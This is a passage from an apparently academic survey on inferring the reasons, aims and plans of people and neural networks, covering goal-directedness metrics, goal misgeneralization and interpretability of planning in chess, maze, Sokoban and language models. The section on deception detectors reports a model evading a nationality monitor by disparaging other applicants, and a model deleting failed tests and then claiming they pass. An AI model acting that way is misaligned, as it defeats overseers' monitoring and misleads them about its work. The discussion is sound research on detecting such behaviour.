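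About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 without those people. People were worse at describing their method, such as whether they had ignored minor attributes. Between 35% and 47% got this completely right, compared with 17% expected from guessing.

The conditions were favourable, since participants had the nine attributes in front of them and the researchers had told them to pay attention to how they chose. By contrast, nobody had suggested to the stocking shoppers that position might matter. Together, the experiments suggest that people are fairly good at knowing which of their considerations made a difference, but bad at noticing influences they never considered. Motivating reasons are considerations, so people may know them better than they know the causes of their behaviour in general.

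### A double standard for machines

The more pessimistic view of self-knowledge has played a large part in arguments about AI. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue that critics of opaque AI apply a double standard. A judge can say which facts affected a sentence and roughly how much each one counted, but nobody knows how her brain arrived at those weights, and she may be unaware of a prejudice that affected them. We accept this from judges, yet a House of Lords committee wrote in 2018 that nobody should deploy an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system can fully explain its decisions.

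Zerilli and colleagues would ask machines for the kind of explanation we ask of people. For example, an insurer's program might tell a driver that she would have got the lowest rate if she had done at most 10% of her driving at night. They think the standard should depend on how much is at stake, not on whether a person or a machine decides. Their claim that people are "frequently mistaken" about their motives now looks too strong when people choose deliberately between listed options. It is still plausible when the motive is prejudice, which people seldom treat as a consideration.

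Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, objects that human opacity is safer even if people are just as opaque as AI systems. People's hidden processes evolved slowly and are similar from person to person, and we have long observed their results. AI systems change quickly and differ in their data and goals. A prejudiced official tends to be prejudiced in familiar ways, but a program's biases may be new. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also argue that we should sometimes demand more transparency from algorithms than from people.

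This dispute is about what to require of a system before we let it make decisions, so neither side has to say whether the system has reasons. Zerilli and colleagues explicitly leave open whether even people really have beliefs and desires.

### Living up to a stated reason

Uwe Peters's objection in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, that people hold themselves to the reasons they give, also bears on the double standard. Peters argues that a report that was false of one decision can therefore become true of later ones. Suppose one program predicts that a prisoner will reoffend, and a second program explains that the prediction was based on his age. In fact, the first program relied on his ethnicity, which was correlated with age in its data. The second program has no effect on the first, so the explanation will be just as false for the next thousand prisoners unless a programmer notices.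 An official who gave the same false explanation would be under some pressure to start going by age, since people would criticise her if she didn't.

Peters uses choice blindness as evidence. In follow-up studies, people who saw the same two faces again tended to choose the one they had been tricked into defending. In another experiment, researchers misled people about how they had rated a political statement. Many accepted the false rating, and their attitudes stayed changed for at least a week, especially among those who had given reasons for it. Grassi and colleagues suspect that such shifts happen because people change their minds and forget their first choice.

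Even if giving reasons causes the shift, these results show only that people stick to a *choice*, which is less than Peters needs. Someone who says she chose a face for its dark hair may choose the same face next week without caring any more about dark hair. A better test would be to show her new pairs and see whether she now prefers dark-haired women. Peters also argues that people are usually right about their reasons, since others rarely accuse them of inconsistency. That is weak evidence, because nobody would have accused the stocking shoppers of inconsistency either.

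Peters was writing about systems in which one program decides and another explains. A language model that writes out its reasoning before acting is different, because the text it writes becomes part of its input. Suppose we ask a model to rank job applicants, and it begins by writing that experience matters most for this job. That sentence remains in its input from the first applicant to the twentieth. A reason the model states can therefore affect its later decisions, while the explanation program in Peters's systems could not affect what the other program decided.

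The model's written reasoning may not affect its ranking. The model might write about experience but rank the applicants by the prestige of their universities, and models sometimes act against beliefs they have stated. We could test this by changing "experience" to "qualifications" in the model's reasoning and seeing whether the ranking changes. If it does, the ranking depends at least partly on the written reason. If the model ranks the applicants first and explains itself afterwards, the explanation can't have influenced that ranking, though it might influence the next one.

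Any such influence also tends to be short-lived. A manager who says she hires for experience will probably remember this next month, and so will her colleagues. A language model normally starts a new conversation with the same weights as before and without the sentence about experience, unless the developers have given it some form of memory. Peters's objection therefore fails within one conversation, provided the model uses what it writes, but keeps much of its force from one conversation to the next.

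### From people to networks

People are a second example, after the encrypted chess program, of how something can be opaque and still have reasons. Some participants in the film study described badly how much weight they gave to each feature of a film, and nobody else knew those weights until Morris and colleagues estimated them. These participants were still weighing plot against acting when they chose. A sceptic who denied that they had reasons would have to give up the contrast between people and networks that the argument from opacity was meant to establish.

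If a network is as opaque as a person, it doesn't follow that the network has reasons. Our digestion is also opaque to us, and nobody thinks a stomach has reasons for what it does. We need something other than opacity to tell whether a network is more like a person or a stomach.

We have other evidence about people's reasons. When Anna takes an umbrella, we think she wants to stay dry partly because her body and brain are much like ours, and we would want the same. We have also spent our lives predicting what people will do from what they believe and want. If two friends arrange to meet at the station at six, each can usually count on the other to turn up.

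A network doesn't share our biology. A language model learned our vocabulary from human writing, so we should expect it to talk about reasons as we do whether or not it has any. Successful prediction could count in a network's favour as it does in Anna's. But AI systems vary, as Hill points out, so a good record of predicting one model may not help us much with the next, which may have been trained differently. We would have to build up a record for each model by testing it in situations where different aims would lead it to act differently.

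## What behaviour alone can show about aims

If a robot vacuum cleaner breaks a vase, its owner may wonder whether it was trying to break the vase or just cleaning nearby. She can't read its software, but she can watch what it does and put it in new situations. Researchers have proposed ways to use such observations to score how strongly a system's behaviour points to a given aim. These scores work well in simple cases, but several aims can often explain the same behaviour equally well.

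### Comparing a system with the best and worst attempts

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, compare what a system does with what it could have done. Let P_max be the chance that the vase breaks if the robot does everything it can to break it, and P_min the chance if it does everything it can to keep the vase safe. Let P be the chance given how the robot actually chooses its moves. Then

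scope of agency = P_max − P_min

intention quotient = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

The scope of agency measures how much the outcome depends on the robot. The intention quotient is 0 for a robot that protects the vase as well as possible and 1 for a robot that does its best to break it.

Suppose that when the robot is two metres from the vase, P_max is 0.9, P_min is 0.1 and P is 0.7. The scope of agency is 0.8 and the intention quotient is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. A moment later the robot is skidding across a wet floor towards the vase, and the three chances are 0.95, 0.85 and 0.86. The quotient falls to 0.1, but so does the scope of agency, because the robot can now hardly change what happens. Cano Córdoba and colleagues therefore weight each moment's quotient by its scope of agency, which gives (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.1)/0.9, or about 0.68. A plain average would be 0.43, which is too low because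 it gives the robot's last-second effort to avoid the vase as much weight as its earlier behaviour.

Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, applied the method to a simulated car that hits a pedestrian. A parked truck hides the pedestrian from the car, and a puddle makes the brakes less effective. The car's intention quotient was 0.73, but its scope of agency was only 0.18, below the 0.5 that Cano Córdoba required for a verdict. Cano Córdoba then varied the puddle, the truck and the pedestrian's caution to see what the car would have done. Over 21 versions of the accident, the average quotient was 0.84 and the scope of agency reached 0.50, which was enough to count as evidence that the car was trying to hit the pedestrian. That verdict was correct, since Cano Córdoba had programmed the car to do so whenever it had the chance. A cautious driver scored 0.14. A reckless driver that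 ignored pedestrians scored 0.53, between the thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75, and the method reached no verdict on it even after 100 versions.

So we can sometimes get good evidence of a system's aim without looking inside it, as long as we can find out what it would do in situations that never happened and we have an accurate model of its surroundings. The model of this one street had about 120,000 possible states.

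The method ignores what the system believes. Cano Córdoba imagines a car that misreads speed-limit signs and takes 30 for 80. It speeds only in slow zones, so it seems to be trying to break low limits, when it is trying to drive as fast as the law allows. Cano Córdoba replies that this car is as dangerous to other road users as one that does aim to break low limits. That may be what matters in assigning responsibility, but the two cars still have different aims, and clearer signs would change the behaviour of only the car that misreads them.

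The quotient also can't distinguish an aim from a side effect of pursuing it. If the dustiest spot in the room is under the vase, a robot that aims to clean there may score as high for the aim of breaking the vase as a robot that does aim to break it.

### Measuring how much an aim helps us predict

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from Dennett's idea that we may credit a system with aims when this helps us predict its behaviour. Its score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), measures how much better we can predict that behaviour by assuming the system has a certain aim than by guessing at random.

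In their example, a mouse smells cheese either to its left or to its right and moves one way or the other. We assign a utility U of +1 to getting the cheese and −1 to missing it. We then describe a range of imaginary mice that all pursue the cheese, some more competently than others, and are otherwise as random as possible. Such a mouse makes move d with probability

P(d) = e^(βU(d)) / Σ e^(βU(d′))

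where the sum runs over all the available moves. If β is 0, the mouse moves at random, and if β is very large, it nearly always finds the cheese. We pick the β that best predicts the real mouse and calculate

MEG = average of [ln P(d) − ln P_random(d)]

over the moves that the real mouse makes. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best imaginary mouse does the same. The first term averages 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50, and random guessing gives ln 0.5, or −0.69, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

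MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as an amount of evidence. A score of 0.69 means the aim predicted the mouse's move twice as well as chance. Scores add up over decisions, so ten perfect choices between two options would give 6.9, which means the aim would have predicted them 1,024 times as well as chance.

An algorithm can search for the utility function that gives the highest score, so we don't need to know the aim in advance. But the aim it finds may not be the one we expect. MacDermott and colleagues tested agents that had to reach a goal region in a small grid while avoiding a cliff. When they made the region larger, the agents' scores for reaching it fell, because success was easier and so was weaker evidence of that aim. The scores for the best-fitting utility function stayed high, because the agents always headed for the nearest squares in the region, as if they wanted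 only those. The aim that best predicted the agents' behaviour was therefore narrower than the one the researchers had used to calculate it.

The score also depends on which outcomes we consider. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest possible score for the "aim" of doing exactly what it does. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues think we would learn little by scoring a language model on the text it produces. They also warn that a low score doesn't rule out aims, since the system may be pursuing something we didn't measure.

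Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such score can be objective. They imagine putting the mouse in a grid with no cheese. Every movement is then equally good for getting cheese, so we couldn't distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that wanders about. MEG is zero for both, which seems right if we treat it as a measure of how much evidence a mouse's behaviour gives that it wants cheese.

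Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about the precision of aims is harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it may want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. We can draw such distinctions forever. They conclude that the scores only measure how well a model fits a system, not what the system's goal really is. This is a good reason to be modest about fine distinctions, but it doesn't make every description equally good. If a mouse runs to the cheese in a hundred different mazes, "wants cheese" fits its behaviour far better than "wants to stay near the wall", whoever is describing it.

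### Wanting to lose and being bad at it

Computer scientists call the task of inferring aims from behaviour *inverse reinforcement learning*. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell described all the reward functions, or ways of scoring outcomes, for which a given pattern of behaviour would be the best possible. There is always more than one. For example, a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, since all behaviour then scores the same.

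More observation can remove some of this ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that, for a class of agents whose choices stay partly random, observing the same agent in sufficiently different environments, or when it gives more or less weight to the future, can help. But these results assume that we know how the agent turns its aims into actions.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, do not assume that the agent is rational. They divide an agent into a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the agent's skills and biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

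Two chess programs with opposite aims could play exactly the same games. One tries to win and always plays the best move for winning. The other tries to lose but is so bad at it that it always plays the worst move for losing. Even if we knew what they would do in every possible position, we couldn't tell them apart by their moves. MEG doesn't distinguish such cases either. Reversing the sign of the utility function leaves the score unchanged, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69.

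Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help. Putting a minus sign in front of both the reward function and the planner turns the explanation that the program wants to win into the explanation that it wants to lose, so the second is hardly more complicated than the first. An even simpler explanation is that the program wants nothing and its planner just produces these moves. They conclude that we need assumptions about what the agent wants or how it plans, and that we can't get these from observation alone.

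The problem is just as serious for people. Anna might take an umbrella because she wants to get wet and is very bad at achieving it. We dismiss this possibility because we assume that people are usually reasonably good at getting what they want. It seems fair to assume the same of a chess program that became strong through training, since it is hard to see why training would have produced a program that aims to lose and always fails. The assumption helps much less when a system makes ordinary mistakes. A program that often loses its queen may be bad at protecting it or may give it little weight, and we can't tell which without knowing how skilful the program is.

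### The coin at the end of the level

Even a skilful system can leave us in doubt about its aim. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The network earned a reward only for getting the coin. The training levels varied a great deal, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the character usually ran past it to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as competently as before.

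In the training levels, the coin was at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" predicted the same behaviour. The two measures above couldn't have separated these aims using those levels alone, because an intention quotient of 0.95 for reaching the coin would have meant 0.95 for reaching the end.

Success rates can also mislead us. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a network that trained on 100,000 levels and then got the moved coin in 59.13% of new ones. This may not show that the network was aiming for the coin even slightly, since a baseline agent got it 55.50% of the time. A character on its way to the end of a level often runs into the coin by accident, and the trained network may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

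Moving the coin did not show whether the network was aiming for the wall or simply moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the character pass through the wall. The character reached the wall 114 times and kept going every time. They also trained a network to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so colour had mattered more than shape. In each case the researchers learned more about the aim by separating two things that had always occurred together.

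We may be able to tell from a system's behaviour that it has some aim before we can tell which one. Langosco and colleagues tested whether a system in a simple grid was more likely to be heading for some particular square or following an arbitrary rule. When the system went to the goal's training location, although the goal had moved, they put the probability that it was pursuing a goal at 0.9999. When it got stuck after starting from an unfamiliar place, the probability was only 0.07. These figures depend on prior assumptions, and the only aim considered was reaching a particular square. Still, they show that a system heading for the wrong place can behave quite differently from one heading nowhere in particular.

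Better training can also make an aim less ambiguous. The network was much more likely to pursue the coin if just 2% of its training levels had the coin in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that networks went on to find coins anywhere in a level even when the coin's position in training varied only within the rightmost fifth. But someone had to realise that the coin's position might matter, and it is much harder to list everything that might matter when training a system that can discuss any subject.

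### What language models believe and want

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain why this is so hard for language models. They consider how to test a tool for detecting strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome. Testing it requires examples known to be deceptive and others known to be honest, so we already need to know what the model believed and was trying to achieve in each case.

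If we know two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions, we can often work out the third. When a hungry dog runs to the kitchen, we can infer that it expects food there because we have a good idea of what dogs want. With a language model, we are often unsure about both its beliefs and its desires, so its actions may fit many combinations of the two.

Behaviour that looks planned may be a habit. A dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then goes out and plays, may want its owner to believe something false, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when its owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining regardless, that is some evidence of a habit. They raise the same question about a model that was rewarded in training for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities. A monitor penalised it for mentioning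 nationality, and it learned to get past the monitor by describing the other applicants more critically. They would guess that this was a habit, because the training was so narrow, but they think it would take investigation to find out.

It is hard to infer a model's beliefs from its behaviour because models so readily play roles. In one test, researchers tell a model that it is a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents beneath the White House. There has been an incident, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story. If it was writing fiction, it wasn't lying, just as novelists don't lie when their characters do. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would be most likely to write prompts like those in this test, it very often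 guessed an AI safety researcher. This suggests that it could tell the situation was artificial, though it may not have considered this until they asked.

In other cases, a prompt may really change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to get Gemini to admit that it wasn't. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. If Gemini had come to believe that it was Qwen, it was mistaken but wasn't lying. We can't tell whether it was lying just by comparing its answer with what it says in other conversations, because its beliefs may differ between them.

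A model may knowingly give a wrong answer without trying to deceive. One prompt contained a multiple-choice question about viruses, a statement that a correct answer would help the user make a biological weapon, and an instruction to reply with a single letter. Google's Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plans. Someone trying to fool the user would be unlikely to add that. Smith and colleagues think Gemma probably wanted both to refuse and to follow the format instruction. They also mention that it may have wanted to deceive but couldn't stop itself from adding the explanation.

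With people, we can often compare words with deeds. If an engineer says a bridge is safe but avoids driving over it, we doubt that she believes it. A chatbot that only writes text has no separate actions to compare with its words, so if it contradicts itself, we may not know which statement expresses its belief. Smith and colleagues therefore suggest studying models that act through software tools. Suppose a model deletes the tests its program failed, then says that all the tests pass. This mismatch between word and action is better evidence than two conflicting sentences, but we might still have to ask whether the model thought the task was real and whether it understood what the tests were for.

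When we give such a model a task, we also need to separate its aims from its abilities. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Tom Everitt and colleagues, who estimate a language model's abilities in controlled conditions, calculate the best it could do with those abilities, and compare this with what it actually does. Suppose a model's separate abilities should let it find the cheapest flight 90% of the time, but it succeeds only 40% of the time when we ask it to book one. Lack of ability doesn't explain the difference, so the model may not be trying very hard.

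A test that measures effort separately from skill improves on other measures, which give low scores to a clumsy agent that tries hard. But the test gives the model an aim. If the model falls short, it may be pursuing something else, or nothing in particular. Even a good result leaves open whether the model wants to help or is helping only because it expects this to serve some other aim.

### When past success is not enough

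Suppose that we assume a network wants the coin, and this correctly predicts its behaviour in every one of 100,000 levels. By a standard statistical rule, we could be 95% confident that the prediction would fail in no more than about 3 in every 100,000 further levels of the same kind. The rule doesn't cover levels with the coin in a new place, where we need some reason to think that whatever made the prediction work so far will still be there.

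We usually have a reason to expect people's behaviour to carry over to new situations. If Anna moves to a country she has never visited, we expect her to keep avoiding the rain, because we know roughly why people dislike being cold and wet. For a network, the reason might come from knowing what happens inside it, or from its training, for instance if it learned to reach a coin in a game where the coin's position varied widely. So we don't always need to explain the network's internals. We can trust a chess program in new positions if we have seen it play well in a great variety of others.

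The case for looking inside a network is strongest when we can't safely test the situation we care about. We might want to know how a model would behave if it controlled a power grid and nobody could switch it off. We can't give it the grid to find out, and it might behave differently in a simulation if it could tell it was in one. Rajcic and Søgaard favour realistic simulations, but they accept that we would have to predict how people will use such systems. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that working out the algorithm a network has learned might let us tell its real goal from something that merely coincided with it in the cases we observed, though in 2024 they thought research on this was still in its infancy.

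We should still be careful about what we take an internal signal to mean. Langosco and colleagues' system had one part that chose the character's moves and another, the critic, that estimated the reward still to come. They compared the critic's estimates for 950 images of the game, with and without a visible coin. The coin made no discernible difference, and the estimates were much higher at the end of the level. Someone who knew this beforehand could have predicted that the character would ignore the coin. However, the estimates were highest just before the wall, so the same person would probably have predicted that the character would stop there, but it ran through the wall every time.

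## Plans and targets found inside trained networks

Researchers often look for signals inside a network with a *probe*, a small model that learns to read a given piece of information from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the network may not use it. Similarly, a fuel gauge's needle follows the level in the tank, but pushing it to "full" won't take the car any further. To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers need an *intervention*, in which they change an activation and observe what happens to the output. They have tried this on several networks that seem to pursue targets or follow plans, with mixed results.

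### Redirecting a mouse in a maze

Besides their CoinRun network, Langosco and colleagues trained a network to move a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When it could be anywhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top right instead. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined about 5,000 mazes in which the mouse had to choose between the two. They could predict its choice 82.4% of the time by taking three distances into account, compared with 71.4% by always guessing "cheese". If two pieces of cheese were the same number of steps away, for example, the mouse was more likely to go for the one nearer in a straight line. They concluded that the network has more than one aim and that the layout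 of the maze affects which one it pursues.

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, called channels, each of which is a rough map of the maze. Mini and colleagues looked through them and found 11 with high values where the cheese was. They then ran the network on one maze while replacing these 11 channels with their values from another maze. The network's preferred move at the point of choice changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. They could also redirect the mouse by changing just one of the 32,768 activations. The mouse often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

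The researchers could steer the mouse to some squares but not all. In small mazes, the average probability of each step along the direct route to the chosen square was 0.65 when they edited one channel and 0.70 when they edited all 11. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either edit, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese that they didn't find.

Another doubt is that the edits may have changed something more like a belief about where the cheese is than a desire for it. If you change a café's address in a friend's phone and she walks to the wrong street, you have shown that she uses the address, but you haven't changed her desire for coffee. The 11 channels may be like the address. In another experiment, Mini and colleagues recorded how adding cheese to a maze changed the activations, then subtracted this difference while the network was running. The mouse became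 much less likely to go for the cheese, but often it behaved as if there were no cheese in the maze. A representationalist could still count this as progress, since these internal states stand for a place and guide the mouse there even when nothing is there.

### Looking ahead in chess

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether the chess engine Leela Chess Zero works through future moves or relies on rules of thumb. Leela normally combines a network with a separate program that searches possible continuations. The researchers studied the network alone, which chooses a move in a single pass through its 15 layers and still has a Lichess rating of over 2600.

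Jenner and colleagues collected about 22,500 chess puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version did not. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. The network has separate activations for each square. If it looks ahead, the activations on h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, although the rook isn't there yet. To test this, they altered each position slightly, for instance by removing a piece, and copied the resulting activations for one square into a run on the original position. When they did this for the square of the third move (h4 in the example), the log odds of the correct first move fell by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. The most sensitive of the other squares, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, produced an average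 fall of 0.55, which would take 50% down to 37%.

They also found a route by which this information reaches the first move. About 1.5 million numbers in the network control how much each square draws on the others. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting the one that links the third move's square to the first move's to zero had an effect that would cut a probability of 50% to 18% or lower. A probe could read the third move from the activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained copy of the network.

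Jenner and colleagues chose difficult puzzles with one clear solution, and the network may rely on rules of thumb in ordinary positions. They also didn't test whether it compares several lines of play. Cruz (2025) has since reported, in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, that it considers alternatives and can process positions up to seven moves ahead. We still have no full description of how the network does this.

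The network was already choosing moves this way before anyone examined the activations on h4. Its opacity had hidden this fact, as in the case of the encrypted chess program.

However, finding a plan doesn't show that the plan decided the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the same network would have played if its later layers had contributed nothing. In 8,648 puzzles, the winning move ranked first at some earlier layer, but the complete network ranked another move first. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. The network was still looking ahead in the 8,648 puzzles, and a probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy.

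Most of the lost solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Its last layers seemed to favour safety. When Sandmann and colleagues changed the activations in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led it to solve 519 that it had previously failed and fail 129 that it had previously solved. In the lost puzzles, then, the winning plan was present in the network but didn't determine its move, a bit like Alice's wish to send e-mails, which was real but wasn't why she went to the office. It is still reasonable to say that the network is trying to win, but knowing that it also favours safe moves makes its play easier to predict.

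### Planning a route in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small warehouse. The player can't pull, so one careless push may make the level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used trial and error to train a network with no built-in means of predicting what its moves would do. Researchers had known since 2019 that networks of this design play as if they plan, for example by doing better when they have extra time to compute. Bush and colleagues set a stricter test, counting the network as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by their predicted consequences, and acted on them.

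Bush and colleagues' probes predicted, for each square, whether the player would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. Probes with only 160 parameters did this far better from the network's activations than from the board. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at once. In some levels, the network first planned a route that looked good but was impossible, then replaced it with a longer one. The plans also improved when the researchers made the player stand still for its first five steps.

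They then intervened in 200 levels that had a short path and a long one. They added the signal for "never step here" to squares on the short path, and the signal for a step in the right direction at the start of the long path. Depending on the layer they edited, the player took the long path in 90% to 99% of cases. Random signals of similar strength sent it that way in 28% to 34%. Making the player push a box the long way round was harder. It worked in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random signals.

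After the "never step here" edit, the player found another way to the same boxes and still solved the level, as we would expect if it was trying to get the boxes onto the targets. The edit may, however, have worked like an imaginary wall, changing what the network registered about the warehouse rather than its plan. It changed the player's route but not its destination, whereas the maze experiment changed where the mouse was going. The evidence that the network *evaluates* its plans is weaker, since it comes mainly from examples of plans that changed for the better. Bush and colleagues also leave open whether other kinds of networks learn to plan in settings less orderly than a grid.

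### Choosing the rhyme first

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time, but it can pick possible rhymes before it starts a line of verse. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed these features and activated one for "green" instead, the model wrote a different line that led up to "green". They made similar substitutions in 25 other poems, and the line ended with the substituted word 70% of the time. The substitution had an effect only when it was made at the line break. The planned word also influenced the words before it, since the "rabbit" features helped to produce "like" in "like a starving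 rabbit".

Ending the line with "rabbit" seems to qualify as an aim, though it lasts for only seven words. The researchers found planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, their tool may have missed the plan, or the model may have chosen the final word without planning it.

Researchers disagree about what should count as planning of this kind. A probe could predict the future output of a program that only prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, yet such a program needs no plan. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, therefore count a model as planning only if it has an internal state that causes it to produce a particular later word and to write something suitable before that word. They tested this with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an" rather than "a", a model must already represent "accountant".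 Of the five models they tested in Alibaba's Qwen-3 family, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, did this reliably. Switching off the features for the planned word made it worse at choosing "an".

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the "accountant" features favour "an" directly, in which case the model needn't be preparing for anything. They strengthened those features while holding all the others fixed. This made the effect much weaker, so the features must work largely through others, such as those for saying "a" or "an". But in rhyming couplets, even the larger models seldom planned far ahead. They often identified a rhyme early without building the line around it.

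Other results on rhyme are mixed. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme at the line break in three families of models, but found that only one model, Google's Gemma-3-27B, relied on it there. *What's the plan?*, from 2026, reports that simple changes to the activations can control the rhyme in many models. These findings may be compatible, because a strong enough change to the activations can make a model do something through a mechanism it doesn't normally use.

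### Arithmetic without the schoolbook method

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that four language models do arithmetic using a large collection of simple rules, rather than a procedure like the column-by-column borrowing taught at school. One neuron in Llama3-8B, for instance, is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, as it is for "226 − 68 =", and it makes every answer in that range a little more likely. Other neurons respond to properties such as whether a number is even. If some neurons raise the probability of answers between 150 and 180, others raise that of even numbers, and others raise that of numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, then only 158, 168 and 178 get a boost from all three groups. A few more rules of this sort could pick out the correct answer, 158.

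About 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance, and Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to rules they could name. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time, accuracy on problems to which the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, more than it fell on other problems. It didn't fall further partly because several rules support each answer. Switching off neurons for the rules that applied to a particular problem reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons for other rules.

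The researchers chose the categories themselves, so they may have imposed some human order on the neurons. The models also treat a number such as 226 as a single symbol, which makes column-by-column subtraction difficult. A model that reads separate digits might learn it. These models answered in one step, but a model that writes out its working can follow the schoolbook method on the page, whatever its neurons do at each step.

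A model's own account of its method can be misleading. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku estimated a total near 92 and separately worked out that a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, these yield 95. When researchers at Anthropic asked how it got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had presumably learned to describe addition from human explanations, but learned to add in some other way. The people who chose between identical stockings also gave a plausible account of their choice, but nobody could look inside them to see how they had made it.

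These findings weaken claims about a model's method much more than claims about its aim. A model that adds in an unfamiliar way may be aiming at the right answer as much, or as little, as one that carries the 1. But how far we can trust predictions about a model's answers depends on its method. We would expect a model that had mastered column subtraction to be right whatever the numbers, but one that relies on a collection of rules to fail when the rules give the right answer too little support. Nikankin and colleagues found such failures in Llama3-8B. Saying that the model subtracts should then mean only that it usually gives the right difference for numbers like those we have tried.

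No sharp line separates a collection of small rules from a proper method. Haiku adds numbers in two steps that fit together sensibly, and Leela's look-ahead may consist of many small rules about rooks and knights. Predicting what a network will do depends on how well its parts keep working together in unfamiliar cases.

### Agents that reason before they move

In 2026, researchers began to apply these methods to language model agents. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B mazes written as text and told it to reach a goal square. When the model had to fetch a key to open a door on the way, it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its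 wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Saying that the model is trying to reach the goal therefore describes its behaviour well but incompletely.

Using probes, Arghal and colleagues reconstructed a map of each maze from the model's activations. The maps showed roughly where the player and the goal were but showed the walls poorly. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze would have been correct in the reconstructed one. This suggests that the model often failed because it had the maze wrong, not because it lacked the aim. I think the 58% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because even a randomly wrong map would make some bad moves look good. The model's moves also fitted the real maze better than the reconstructed one. The researchers attribute this to having reduced a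 blurred map to a single best guess for each position.

The researchers could also partly read the model's plans. After the model had reasoned, a probe predicted its next move 66% of the time, compared with 42% beforehand. Predicting a whole sequence was much harder. The best probe got the next five moves exactly right 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) likewise argues that models probably don't plan all of their reasoning before they start to write it.

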